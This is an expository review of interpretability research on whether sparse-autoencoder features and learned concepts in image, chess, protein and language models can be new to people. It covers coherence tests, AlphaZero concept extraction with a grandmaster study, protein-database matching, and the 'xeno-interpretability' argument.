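| Image model and layer | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that passed (of 2,560) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. So the test rarely accepts an accidental match. It is also stricter than comparing directions, because two features can point the same way but fire on different parts of an image. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder directions both had similarities above 0.7.

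The test doesn't require labels, so it works equally well for features nobody can name. Li also wanted to know whether features that passed would have the same names in the other SAE, but could name too few of them from the available image annotations to tell.

### Three criteria for a feature without a concept

*Xeno-Interpretability* proposes three criteria for identifying alien features, which it calls xeno-representations:

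1. Researchers can identify the same internal structure reproducibly across a defined set of contexts.
2. Intervening on it shows that it matters to the model's computation or behaviour.
3. The available methods of interpretation describe it weakly or inconsistently, while the structure itself remains stable.

We can establish the first two without knowing what the structure means. The effect doesn't have to be meaningful to people either. One of the paper's examples is a higher chance that the first and fifteenth words of an output both contain the letter "a". Since a search through enough strange effects will always find one, the paper recommends choosing the measure in advance and testing it on new data.

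The third criterion is the weakest, because it depends on how good the descriptions are. A weak describing model can fail to name an ordinary concept, as in Puri and colleagues' comparison, and labels that look inconsistent can be paraphrases of one another. *Xeno-Interpretability* proposes a framework but does not report a search that used it.

### Combining coherence with label match

Whether a feature is coherent is separate from whether it matches a label, so there are four possible results. Here a feature counts as coherent if it passes the intruder test, or if both its direction and its activations recur across seeds.

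| | A label passes its check | No label passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Keep the label and report its score. Check for a mixture. | Try other describing models, longer texts and the feature's effect on the output. Flag the feature if these fail and it has a causal effect. |
| **Not shown to be coherent** | Retest the label on new inputs and against chance. Keep it if it passes again. | Leave the feature unlabelled and record it as unresolved. Return to it if it has a causal effect. |

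The zinc latent 329 belongs in the lower left cell, though that cell may look contradictory. The latent failed the intruder test and didn't recur, but its label agreed with biologists' records. Other features in that cell will have labels that passed by luck, so features there need a second test.

Most of DECODE's 7,000 or so noisy latents would start in the lower right cell. "Unresolved" is a better description than "noise", because both tests of coherence can miss a real pattern.

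### A procedure for flagging features

The tests can be combined into a procedure for deciding which features to investigate. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

| Step | What to do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose features on one set of inputs and keep another set for testing | Common practice in machine learning |
| 2 | Run intruder detection, with controls whose answers are known | Tested on language and protein models |
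| 3 | Look for the feature in SAEs with other seeds, comparing directions and activations | Tested on language, image and protein models |
| 4 | Continue if the feature passes step 2 or step 3 | Proposal, because requiring both would lose known features |
| 5 | Compare its causal effect with that of matched random directions, and with that of its match in another SAE | Both comparisons tested separately |
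| 6 | Get labels from several sources and score each on new inputs | Tested |
| 7 | Check whether the activating inputs fall into separately named groups | Tested in part, mostly by inspecting examples |
| 8 | Flag the feature if it passes step 5 and steps 6 and 7 find no adequate name | Proposal |

Jedryszek and Crook come closest to running the whole sequence. They tested recurrence and coherence, had a language model describe each latent, and checked the descriptions against biological records. For the 17 latents that passed the intruder test, every description named the right amino acid, but claims about its surroundings were correct in only 11 of the 16 cases they could test. They did not test whether Boltz-1 uses the latents.

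Suppose we apply the procedure to feature C, a hypothetical latent in a language model. In step 2, the judge finds the intruder in 14 of 50 rounds (28%). Guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time, so feature C fails this step. In step 3, it has a close match in seven of nine other SAEs, and the matches fire on mostly the same tokens, so it continues.

In step 5, adding feature C to the model's activations changes the next-token probabilities more than 196 of 200 matched random directions do. The formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives p = (4 + 1) ÷ (200 + 1), or about 0.025. That is reasonable evidence for one feature chosen in advance, but someone testing thousands would need many more random directions and a correction for multiple tests. Removing feature C also changes the output in nearly the same way as removing its match from another SAE, with an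 error of 0.18.

In step 6, three language models describe feature C as "formal writing", "legal text" and "punctuation". On a balanced test of 100 new texts, the descriptions classify 55, 52 and 49 correctly, all below the 59 needed to beat guessing. At this point feature C looks like a good candidate for an alien feature.

Someone then shows the describing models whole paragraphs instead of 32-token excerpts, and one generates the description "text inside a bracket that opened much earlier", which classifies 91 of 100 new texts correctly. Feature C was therefore a missed label, and the intruder judge had failed because the short excerpts never included the opening bracket. If the longer texts had not helped and step 7 had found no mixture, the procedure would have flagged feature C as a coherent feature without a known name until someone found a description that passed.

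## Novelty measured against records of human knowledge

A coherent feature that no describing model can name may still represent something people know well. The models may have missed it, or the knowledge may be in a specialist database that nobody checked. To test whether a feature is new to people, researchers have to compare it with a record of what people know. Two studies have done this in detail, one with a collection of human chess games and the other with a database of biologists' notes on proteins.

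### What novelty means

Novelty is the distance between a coherent feature and a stated record of human knowledge. If the record is a list of concepts, a simple way to measure it is

novelty = 1 − best match score for any concept in the record

Suppose a protein feature's best match scores 0.2 in database X and 0.9 in database Y. Its novelty is 0.8 relative to X and 0.1 relative to Y. It is also 0.1 relative to the two combined, where the best match is still 0.9. Adding entries to a record can lower a feature's novelty but never raise it, so researchers claiming novelty should state which record they used and its date.

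Any low match score would count as novelty under the formula alone, so the definition adds two conditions. First, the record must be a serious attempt to represent what people know. When LINE proposed "weightlifting" for an image feature, that concept was missing from the starting list of class names, but it wasn't new to anyone. Second, the feature must be coherent, because noise matches nothing in any record and would otherwise count as the most novel feature.

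### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations, which makes it a kind of feature.

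AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the likely result. A search procedure then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that explain whole plans, so they used both the network and the search:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's own games in which the final version and an earlier version, rated 75 points lower on the Elo scale for chess players, prefer different moves. This gave 3,974 positions where the choice depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.
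2. For a given position, take the line of play that the search prefers and several lines that it rates clearly lower.
3. Record the network's activations at each step, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the others.
4. Find the vector v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, keeping the sum of the absolute values of its entries as small as possible.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the inequality requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of it as the rejected lines. For a plan that prevents something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum small sets most entries of v to zero, which should remove irrelevant information.

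This procedure doesn't need labels, but Schut and colleagues used labelled positions to check the basic approach. The inequality was true in 92% of held-out cases for strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, and in 76% for concepts that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. Adding a theme's vector to AlphaZero's activations also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme, so at least some of the vectors represent information that the network uses.

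### Teaching the concepts to another network

Many of the candidate vectors applied to only one position or represented familiar ideas. To remove the ones with no general use, Schut and colleagues tested whether a weaker network could learn each concept from examples.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that agreed with the final one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. They trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions, then counted how often both chose the same move in the rest. As a control, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

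In the reported examples, students taught with a concept's positions improved faster on new positions of that kind than the controls did. These students also improved on random positions, but by less. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The filter also tests coherence without requiring a person to see the pattern. A vector that fits one position by accident won't help the student in other positions. But the student has the same design as its teacher, so a concept it can learn may still be too hard for people.

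### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

For the novelty filter, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network. In the last layer of the network's main body, activations spanned 7,857 dimensions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The positions themselves were about equally varied, spanning 730 and 728 dimensions in the network's input format. Schut and colleagues took the difference in activations as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack.

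They then computed a basis for each set of activations, which is a list of directions at right angles to one another that together can produce any activation in the set. Each concept vector v received a score:

novelty score = squared error when rebuilding v from k human-game directions − squared error when rebuilding v from k AlphaZero-game directions

A concept passed only if the score was positive for every value of k that they tried.

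For example, let v be (0, 0.6, 0.8). Suppose the leading human-game directions are (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the leading AlphaZero-game directions are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). With one direction each, the human-game basis rebuilds only the 0.6 component, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The AlphaZero basis rebuilds only the 0.8 component, which leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36, so the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With two directions each, the human-game error is still 0.64 and the AlphaZero error is 0, so the score is 0.64 and the concept passes.

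This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. At these rates, about 240 of every 10,000 candidates would pass the teachability test and 175 would pass both filters.

The novelty filter is weaker evidence than the teachability test. It accepts any positive score, however small, and has no chance baseline. It may also be biased toward AlphaZero's games, because the candidate vectors came from positions in those games, and a basis from the same source might reconstruct them better even if the ideas were old. One way to check would be to extract vectors for well-known ideas from AlphaZero's games and count how many pass.

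Both bases also consist of AlphaZero's activations, so the record is human play as AlphaZero represents it, which may differ from how players think about a position.

### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues then asked four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, to try to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase:

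1. Solve puzzles without help, in about two hours.
2. Study AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, for about an hour.
3. Solve new puzzles for the same concepts, in about two hours.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player gave the wrong reason for the move in written comments. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
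|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The puzzles before and after study were different and varied in difficulty. The study also had no equivalent of the control used for the networks, such as grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so some of the improvement could come from a general feel for AlphaZero's style. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because in the last phase they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

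### New combinations of familiar ideas

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before study and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster wanted to put it immediately. Schut and colleagues note that human players already use bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses. The part that may be new comes later in AlphaZero's calculations, where the weakness justifies sacrificing the queen for long-term advantage.

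They also measured which labelled concepts tend to occur in the same positions as this one. The strongest links were to "space" and "recapture", both ordinary chess terms. A labelling tool with a vocabulary of chess terms might therefore label the concept "space" and give it a reasonable match score. The label would miss the novelty in how AlphaZero combines familiar ideas and when it applies them.

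The grandmasters could explain many of AlphaZero's moves in ordinary chess language, and their scores suggest that they learned at least some of the concepts. The concepts therefore seem to have been new relative to human games but still understandable to people, so novelty alone does not make a feature alien.

The study would have had trouble identifying a concept that people can't learn, because a lack of improvement could also result from too few examples or too little time. For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before study but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that this concept may be inherently difficult or may need more examples.

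### Matching protein features to a database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids much as other language models predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of a small version of ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Each SAE expanded a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 latents.

Simon and Zou's record of human knowledge was Swiss-Prot, a protein database whose entries curators have reviewed. Many entries mark which amino acids form a binding site, a structural pattern or a domain (a section of the chain with its own structure or function). Simon and Zou tested every latent against 433 such concepts on 50,000 proteins.

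An ordinary F1 score would have treated many precise latents unfairly. Latent 7653 fires on two particular positions in a tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside these domains, so its precision was perfect, but it covered only 1.1% of their amino acids, for an F1 score of about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore changed how they measured recall:

precision = activating amino acids that belong to the concept ÷ all activating amino acids

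recall = domains with at least one activating amino acid ÷ all domains

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Latent 7653 fired in every tyrosine recombinase domain in the test set, so its recall and F1 score rose to 1. A latent counted as matched if its F1 score with any concept exceeded 0.5 on each half of the proteins.

| | Matched units in the best layer | Distinct concepts matched |
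|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 2,548 | 143 |
| ESM-2 neurons | 46 | 15 |
| SAE latents from a network with shuffled weights | 0 | 0 |

The row for the shuffled network is a strong chance baseline. Hundreds of its latents responded to a single type of amino acid, but none matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The gap between latents and neurons is smaller in percentages than in counts, because 2,548 is 25% of the latents in a layer and 46 is 14% of the neurons. Latents and neurons differ more in the range of concepts they match.

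With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, a latent that fires in every relevant domain can pass even if almost two thirds of the amino acids that activate it lie outside the concept. But a latent that fires only on one subtype, covering 30% of the domains, fails even with perfect precision, because its F1 score is 0.46. Some unmatched latents may therefore detect a narrower version of a concept that Swiss-Prot already contains.

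A match can also hide a concept missing from the record. Three latents matched one kind of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped structure found in some proteins. One detected that kind precisely, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two responded to beta barrels in general, but their scores of 0.793 and 0.611 passed the cut-off, so they received a label that was too narrow.

### Describing the unmatched protein features

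Across the six layers, fewer than 20% of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept. To look for patterns among the rest, Simon and Zou grouped latents with similar decoder directions. In one group, latents 2244, 6262 and 9047 matched no concept, but all three fired at particular sites in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. The sites differed slightly, and latent 6262 fired on a narrower range of these enzymes.

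Simon and Zou also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 latents, some of which matched a Swiss-Prot concept and some of which didn't. For each latent, they gave Claude about 40 proteins, showing where the latent fired, along with the proteins' Swiss-Prot entries. Claude then used its description to predict the latent's maximum activation in other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. How well a description worked was only weakly correlated with how well the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept (0.11), so many latents without a match could still be described.

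These descriptions don't show that the latents are new to biology. Latent 8386, for example, responds to a structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate but that biologists already call a hexapeptide beta helix. Claude also read each protein's name, family and function in the Swiss-Prot entry, both when writing descriptions and when making predictions. It could often recognise the glycosyltransferases because the entries identified them as such. The entries did not label the specific sites where the latents fired, so these latents were new relative to Swiss-Prot's site annotations but much less so relative to its text.

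### Features that expose missing annotations

Some latents that matched a concept well also fired on proteins not annotated with it. These activations would normally count as false positives, but Simon and Zou found that in some cases the database had wrongly omitted the annotation.

Latent 939 fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it were annotated with this motif. In the exception, the region around the activating amino acid closely resembled the annotated examples, and InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for the protein. Latent 436 fired on a protein with no peptidase S1 domain annotation, but InterPro confirms that the protein has the domain.

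Checking InterPro confirmed that each protein contained the pattern, but not that the latent had found its exact position. Both concepts were already in Swiss-Prot, so the findings were new to that database only as facts about individual proteins. They also show that apparent false alarms can make a latent's match score too low.

In one protein, a glycosyltransferase latent fired on amino acids next to known binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used this pattern to suggest binding sites in similar proteins that had none recorded. No database confirmed these suggestions, and Simon and Zou say that validating them would require further work.

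### Later searches in protein models

Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, show that a record can be much smaller than what a model contains. They trained an SAE with 40,960 latents on a larger version of ESM-2 and compared it with ELM, a database of short functional patterns in proteins. Experiments to identify such patterns are slow, and ELM contained only about 350 in 2025.

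Of the latents, 6,421 often fired on continuous stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, as a detector of short patterns would. Only 146 latents matched an ELM pattern with an AUROC above 0.9. Even if all 146 were among the 6,421, about 98% of the latents that look like pattern detectors would have no match. Because ELM has so few entries, the low match rate reflects its limited coverage more than the nature of the latents.

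Hou and colleagues trained the SAE to give nearby amino acids similar activations, so the continuous stretches are not independent evidence of coherence either. About 400 of the 40,960 latents each fired almost exclusively on one type of amino acid. Latent 27416 matched 17 ELM patterns, all at the end of the protein chain. It fired on 96% of proteins known to have such a pattern but also on 39% of randomly chosen proteins, so it may detect something more general than any of the 17.

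Other researchers use a protein's measured properties to decide which unmatched features to investigate. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, looked for features that predict these properties and hypothesized that those with no known function reflected unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) applies a similar approach to nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features associated with heat resistance corresponded to known causes, such as certain chemical bonds, while others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability.

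The paper calls these amino acids "candidate" stabilisers, and experts interpreted the features by hand. A prediction about heat resistance is easier to test than a claim that a feature is new, because a laboratory can change the amino acid and measure the result. But the clearest confirmations in these protein studies are cases like the Nudix box, where another database already contained the answer.

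### Concepts unknown to the researcher

"Unknown" can also have a weaker meaning. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A concept is known in this sense if the researcher specifies it at the start, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs. It is unknown if the researcher is looking for the concept that answers a question, such as what makes people click on a headline.

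Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain mixed results. In two evaluations, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The first had 113 classification tasks, and classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. In the second, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE latent.

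SAEs did better when researchers needed a list of possibilities. In the headline study, researchers trained an SAE on vectors representing the texts, selected the latents that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods did, and people rated them as more helpful. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs may also be useful for tasks involving known concepts, which some researchers consider more important.

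Concepts found in this way may already appear in records of human knowledge. Peng and colleagues give the example of "surprise", which a researcher may understand well without knowing that it predicts clicks. In that case, only the connection between surprise and clicks is new.

This kind of discovery also depends on a good description. Once a language model has described a latent as "surprise", researchers can mark which headlines are surprising and test whether those get more clicks, without using the latent again, so a wrong description is easy to catch. But if a latent predicts clicks and no description captures it, the test rejects each description and the method misses the latent's link to clicks. The method is therefore best at finding concepts that people can already put into words.

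### Leaving one class out of training

Researchers can study what novelty looks like by planting an unknown for which they know the right answer. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* does this with ten classes of photographs. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from the image model DINOv3, with and without photographs of tench, a kind of fish. They then measured how well the latents could identify tench, using combinations of latents where these worked better than a single one.

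| SAE design | F1 score for tench when included in training | F1 score when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K (keeps only the k strongest latents for each input) | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| ReLU (the standard design, with a penalty on active latents) | 0.87 | 0.74 |

With tench in the training data, a single latent in the Top-K design scored 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of latents learned from other classes still identified many of the tench photographs. In the ReLU design, 94% of the photographs this combination selected were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench photographs. Results for the other nine classes barely changed.

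The paper suggests that such a pattern could help identify novel concepts, because a concept that becomes harder to detect while the others are unaffected may be new to the SAE. This could help check whether a dictionary covers a known concept, but it is less useful for finding an unknown one, because the researchers needed labelled photographs of tench to choose the latents and calculate the scores.

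The researchers also knew how well an SAE could detect tench when its training data included tench. For a truly unknown concept, they would have only the lower score, which would not show that the concept was new because some familiar classes are also hard to detect. Tench was unusually easy to separate from other classes in DINOv3's activations, so a less distinctive class might give a different result.

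The record in this experiment was the SAE's training data, which did not include tench. DINOv3 already represented tench clearly, and people already knew of it. The partial success still shows that a dictionary can express much of a concept it lacks by combining concepts it has. Searching for novel concepts one latent at a time could therefore miss such a combination, while allowing combinations could make a new concept look familiar.

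### Hard cases for the definition

The Nudix annotation was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro, so the definition correctly counts it as novel relative to Swiss-Prot only. Researchers would have to check every record to show that something is new to science, so in practice they can only name the records they have searched.

Rediscoveries are also fairly easy to classify. AlphaZero never studied human games, yet Schut and colleagues found directions in its activations for strategic themes that human players had already named. These themes aren't novel, and neither is the zinc latent that Jedryszek and Crook found in Boltz-1, because novelty doesn't depend on how a network arrived at a concept. Rediscoveries are still useful as controls, because a method that can't find known patterns without their labels is unlikely to find unknown ones.

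Concepts that experts use but have never written down are harder to account for. Swiss-Prot contains only what curators have entered, so a pattern that biologists recognise by eye but have never named would count as novel. A collection of games is a better record in this respect, because players' habits affect their moves even if no book describes those habits.

Human games can mislead in the opposite way, since strong players may know an idea but rarely choose to use it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw by advancing a pawn. A grandmaster called this a "very clear and important theme" but said that practically no one would play the move, because other moves carried no risk and gave the opponent a chance to make a mistake.

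Testing experts can reveal some of this unwritten knowledge. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of the 52 puzzles before they saw any of its analysis. They may have worked out some of these moves by calculation, but others may have involved ideas they already knew. If experts can solve a concept's puzzles without help, the concept is a weak candidate for novelty, even if it passes a filter based on games.

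Novelty can also disappear over time. Players have studied AlphaZero's games for years, and a book published in 2019 described its habit of advancing pawns at the edges of the board. Recent human games may therefore contain ideas learned from AlphaZero, which would make those ideas look less novel than they were when AlphaZero first played them.

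## The argument that some features match no human concept

Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero that seem to have been new but still understandable to people. *Xeno-Interpretability* goes further and argues that a language model may represent and use distinctions that no available human concept adequately expresses. It does not show that such features are likely.

### The steps of the argument

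The paper defines three sets for any given model:

- M contains the distinctions that the model represents and uses.
- H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them.
- X contains the rest, so X = M \ H.

If a model used only five distinctions, and people could express three of them, M would have five members, H three and X two. H contains only distinctions that the model uses, so a concept that people have but the model lacks is in neither M nor H.

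The argument that X may have members runs as follows:

1. Training favours internal distinctions that help the model predict text, whether or not people can understand them.
2. Finite descriptions cover only some of the possible properties of a model's internal states.
3. Interpretability methods mostly look for concepts that researchers already have, so it proves little that they mostly find familiar ones.
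4. A model may therefore use distinctions that no human concept expresses. Whether any model does is a question for experiments.

### What training rewards

The paper supports the first premise with universal approximation theorems, which show that suitable networks can approximate very broad classes of functions to any desired accuracy. The theorems require a function to have mathematical properties such as continuity, but they don't require it to be understandable to people. However, they establish only that suitable weights exist, so they don't show which functions a network learns to compute in training.

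Networks that process signals unfamiliar to people are better evidence. An electronic nose records how an array of gas sensors responds over time, and some touch sensors record contact as images of a deforming surface. A network trained on such signals may learn useful distinctions that people have no category for.

Language models are a less promising place to look for such features, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. The paper accepts that this, along with later training on human instructions and preferences, should produce a large overlap with human concepts. People do leave patterns in their writing that they don't notice. For example, authors differ in how often they use small words such as "upon", and a model could use that to tell them apart. But the pattern is easy to describe once somebody points it out. The first premise therefore gives us much more reason to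 expect distinctions that nobody has noticed than distinctions that nobody could express.

Human text isn't the only source of overlap either, since AlphaZero and Boltz-1 arrived at familiar chess themes and zinc-binding sites without it.

### Possible properties and the ones a model uses

The second premise rests on a proof about the sizes of infinite sets. Let Z be the set of all states that a layer's activations can take. A property is any subset of Z, such as all the states in which the model represents Paris. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code, so we could list every description in order of length.

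No list can contain every property if Z is infinite. Take any list of properties Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, … and choose a different state for each, z₁, z₂, z₃, …. Then build a new property by this rule:

include zₙ if Qₙ leaves it out, and leave zₙ out if Qₙ includes it

Some properties have no finite description, by Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. We can list all finite descriptions, and so list the properties they describe as Q₁, Q₂, and so on. Given an infinite list of distinct objects z₁, z₂, and so on, we can define a new property that each zₙ has exactly when it lacks Qₙ. The new property differs from Q₁ on z₁, from Q₂ on z₂, and so on, so it isn't on the list and has no finite description.

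Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z has a finite number of states, N, and there are 2ᴺ properties. In principle, a person could describe any property by listing the states that have it. As the paper acknowledges, the gap then becomes one of description length. For example, a tiny layer with ten activations that can each take four values has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 states and therefore 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ properties. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits (about 125 characters), so almost every property needs a much longer one.

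As the paper makes clear, almost every one of those properties is also an arbitrary collection of states that has no role in the network's computation. The paper counts something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity and plays a reproducible part in that computation, and it leaves open how many representations lack a description. The same proof would work for the possible orders of a pack of cards, which contains no alien concepts, so the proof alone does not show that a network contains any.

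The proof also concerns finite descriptions, not descriptions in terms of human concepts, which an alien feature would lack. One of the paper's examples of a finite description is "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold *t*". The same wording works for any direction, so every feature that researchers can locate has a finite description.

### Familiar results from familiar searches

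The third premise is the most convincing. Networks could organise information in a vast number of ways, yet interpretability research keeps finding familiar things such as sentiment, refusal and place names. The paper compares this to Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life, and suggests that researchers found familiar things because they were looking for them. Probes need labelled examples, Network Dissection needs a list of concepts, and methods that look for a personality trait start from a description of the trait.

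Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make the related complaint that researchers typically match a model's internals to everyday psychological categories such as belief and desire. They consider these methods too fragile and want interpretability to start from behaviour.

A plausible label may be only weak evidence that a feature is ordinary. Suppose 100 of 1,000 features are alien, meaning they match no human concept, and a tool gives a plausible label to 95% of the ordinary features and 90% of the alien ones. It labels 855 ordinary features and 90 alien ones, so 9.5% of the labelled features are alien, compared with 10% of all features. Having a label therefore barely changes the chance that a feature is alien. If the tool labelled only 10% of the alien features, about 1% of the labelled features would be alien, and a label would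 be good evidence that a feature is ordinary.

But a biased search only weakens the evidence against alien features, without providing evidence for them. The premise also applies less to SAEs than to probes, because SAE training involves no words and the bias enters only when someone labels or evaluates the latents. SAEs also return unfamiliar things, such as the thousands of noisy latents in the DECODE study.

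### Love and Gödel's theorem

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on what makes a concept "adequate", and the paper gives no way to measure adequacy. Two of its thought experiments show why this matters.

One asks what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. People can name points between love and hate, such as affection or indifference, but have no scale that runs from love to a theorem. A model may represent both as points in the same space, and then every mixture is a definite point:

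z(α) = (1 − α) × z_love + α × z_Gödel

The midpoint is at α = 0.5. Any two points have a midpoint, so the paper doesn't claim that its existence matters, but it would matter if the model used the midpoint in some stable way. The paper describes a hypothetical experiment in which researchers steer a model from one end to the other, and the model's descriptions of relationships gradually fill with talk of consistency and limitation, then self-reference.

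Whether the midpoint between the love direction and the Gödel direction would reveal a new distinction depends on what each direction does separately. Suppose the love direction raises the score of "devotion" by 4 and the Gödel direction raises the score of "proof" by 4. If the midpoint raises each score by 2, the model is representing both ideas at half strength, and those two ideas fully describe the midpoint. If the midpoint instead raises "paradox" by 5, when neither direction alone affects that word, the two ideas don't explain the increase.

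People combine known concepts freely, so an odd combination isn't necessarily alien. The paper makes the same point, using mermaids and centaurs as examples of things that are unfamiliar but easy to understand. A person who saw enough of the midpoint's effects might describe it, roughly correctly, as "commitment that can't justify itself".

### A feature for overturned expectations

The other thought experiment concerns a hypothetical feature that fires on all of these:

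- a deceptive promise in a conversation;
- a deceptive cadence, where music seems about to end on its home chord but moves to another;
- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies;
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program;
- a picture in which an object that first stood out turns out to be part of the background.

"Expectation violation" seems to cover the list, but the paper suggests that the model may be tracking something more precise, which the phrase only approximates. We could check by testing the phrase on new inputs. If the feature does not activate for surprise parties and sudden loud noises, the phrase is too broad.

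A claim that a feature matches no human concept needs a limit on the length of the description and a minimum score for how well it predicts the feature. Suppose "expectation violation" predicts a feature with an F1 score of 0.45, a carefully worded sentence reaches 0.70, and a full page of conditions reaches 0.95. If an adequate concept must fit in a short phrase and score at least 0.8, the feature matches no human concept, but it does match one if a page is allowed. With no limit on length, every feature matches some concept, because a long enough description can list the inputs. Researchers should set both the length limit and the required score before they look at the feature.

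The paper's list of hypothetical examples shows how unclear the boundary is. One example is the "echoid", which makes distant words more likely to share a spelling feature. The paper says people can describe this regularity completely, so by its definition the echoid should belong in H. Another, the "syntactic braid", tracks clause depth, position, punctuation and sentence length together. No grammatical term covers that combination, but it can be described in a sentence.

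Failing to find a name for a feature is also weak evidence that none exists, because finding the right description may require looking at different data. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports features in the first two layers of a language model that seemed to depend on how far along a line of text a token was. To find more, the researchers averaged each feature's activation at every character position. Ten features rose and fell smoothly, each over its own range of positions, and the ranges became wider further along the line. The pattern was obvious in a graph of activation against character position, but not in the words that activated the features.

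### Designating a feature without interpreting it

The paper's main reply to such objections is that designating a representation is a separate task from interpreting it. Designating a representation means specifying which one is under study, by a number, coordinates or a procedure that finds it. Interpreting it means saying in human concepts what it represents. Researchers can designate a representation without interpreting it. For example, they might know which proofs, musical passages and social situations a feature responds to, which other features lie near it, and how suppressing it changes the output, but still have no short answer to what it represents.

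This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unnamed feature can't be studied. It also helps with a well-known objection from philosophy. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson argued that it is hard to make sense of a language that completely fails to translate into ours, and that nobody could be in a position to judge that others have radically different concepts. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Shane Denson uses this argument against M. Beatrice Fazi's claim that language models build self-enclosed worlds. Fazi replies in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that they do construct "a representational world within".

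*Xeno-Interpretability* makes a narrower claim than Fazi does. It predicts that H is large, so most of the model's distinctions would translate. Davidson's worry about evidence still applies to the rest, because a distinction we can't translate may not mean anything. Designation partly answers this worry, since a feature's recurrence and causal effects can show, without translation, that it is more than noise.

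But designation can't show that a feature belongs in X, so the paper's three criteria for finding such features identify only candidates.

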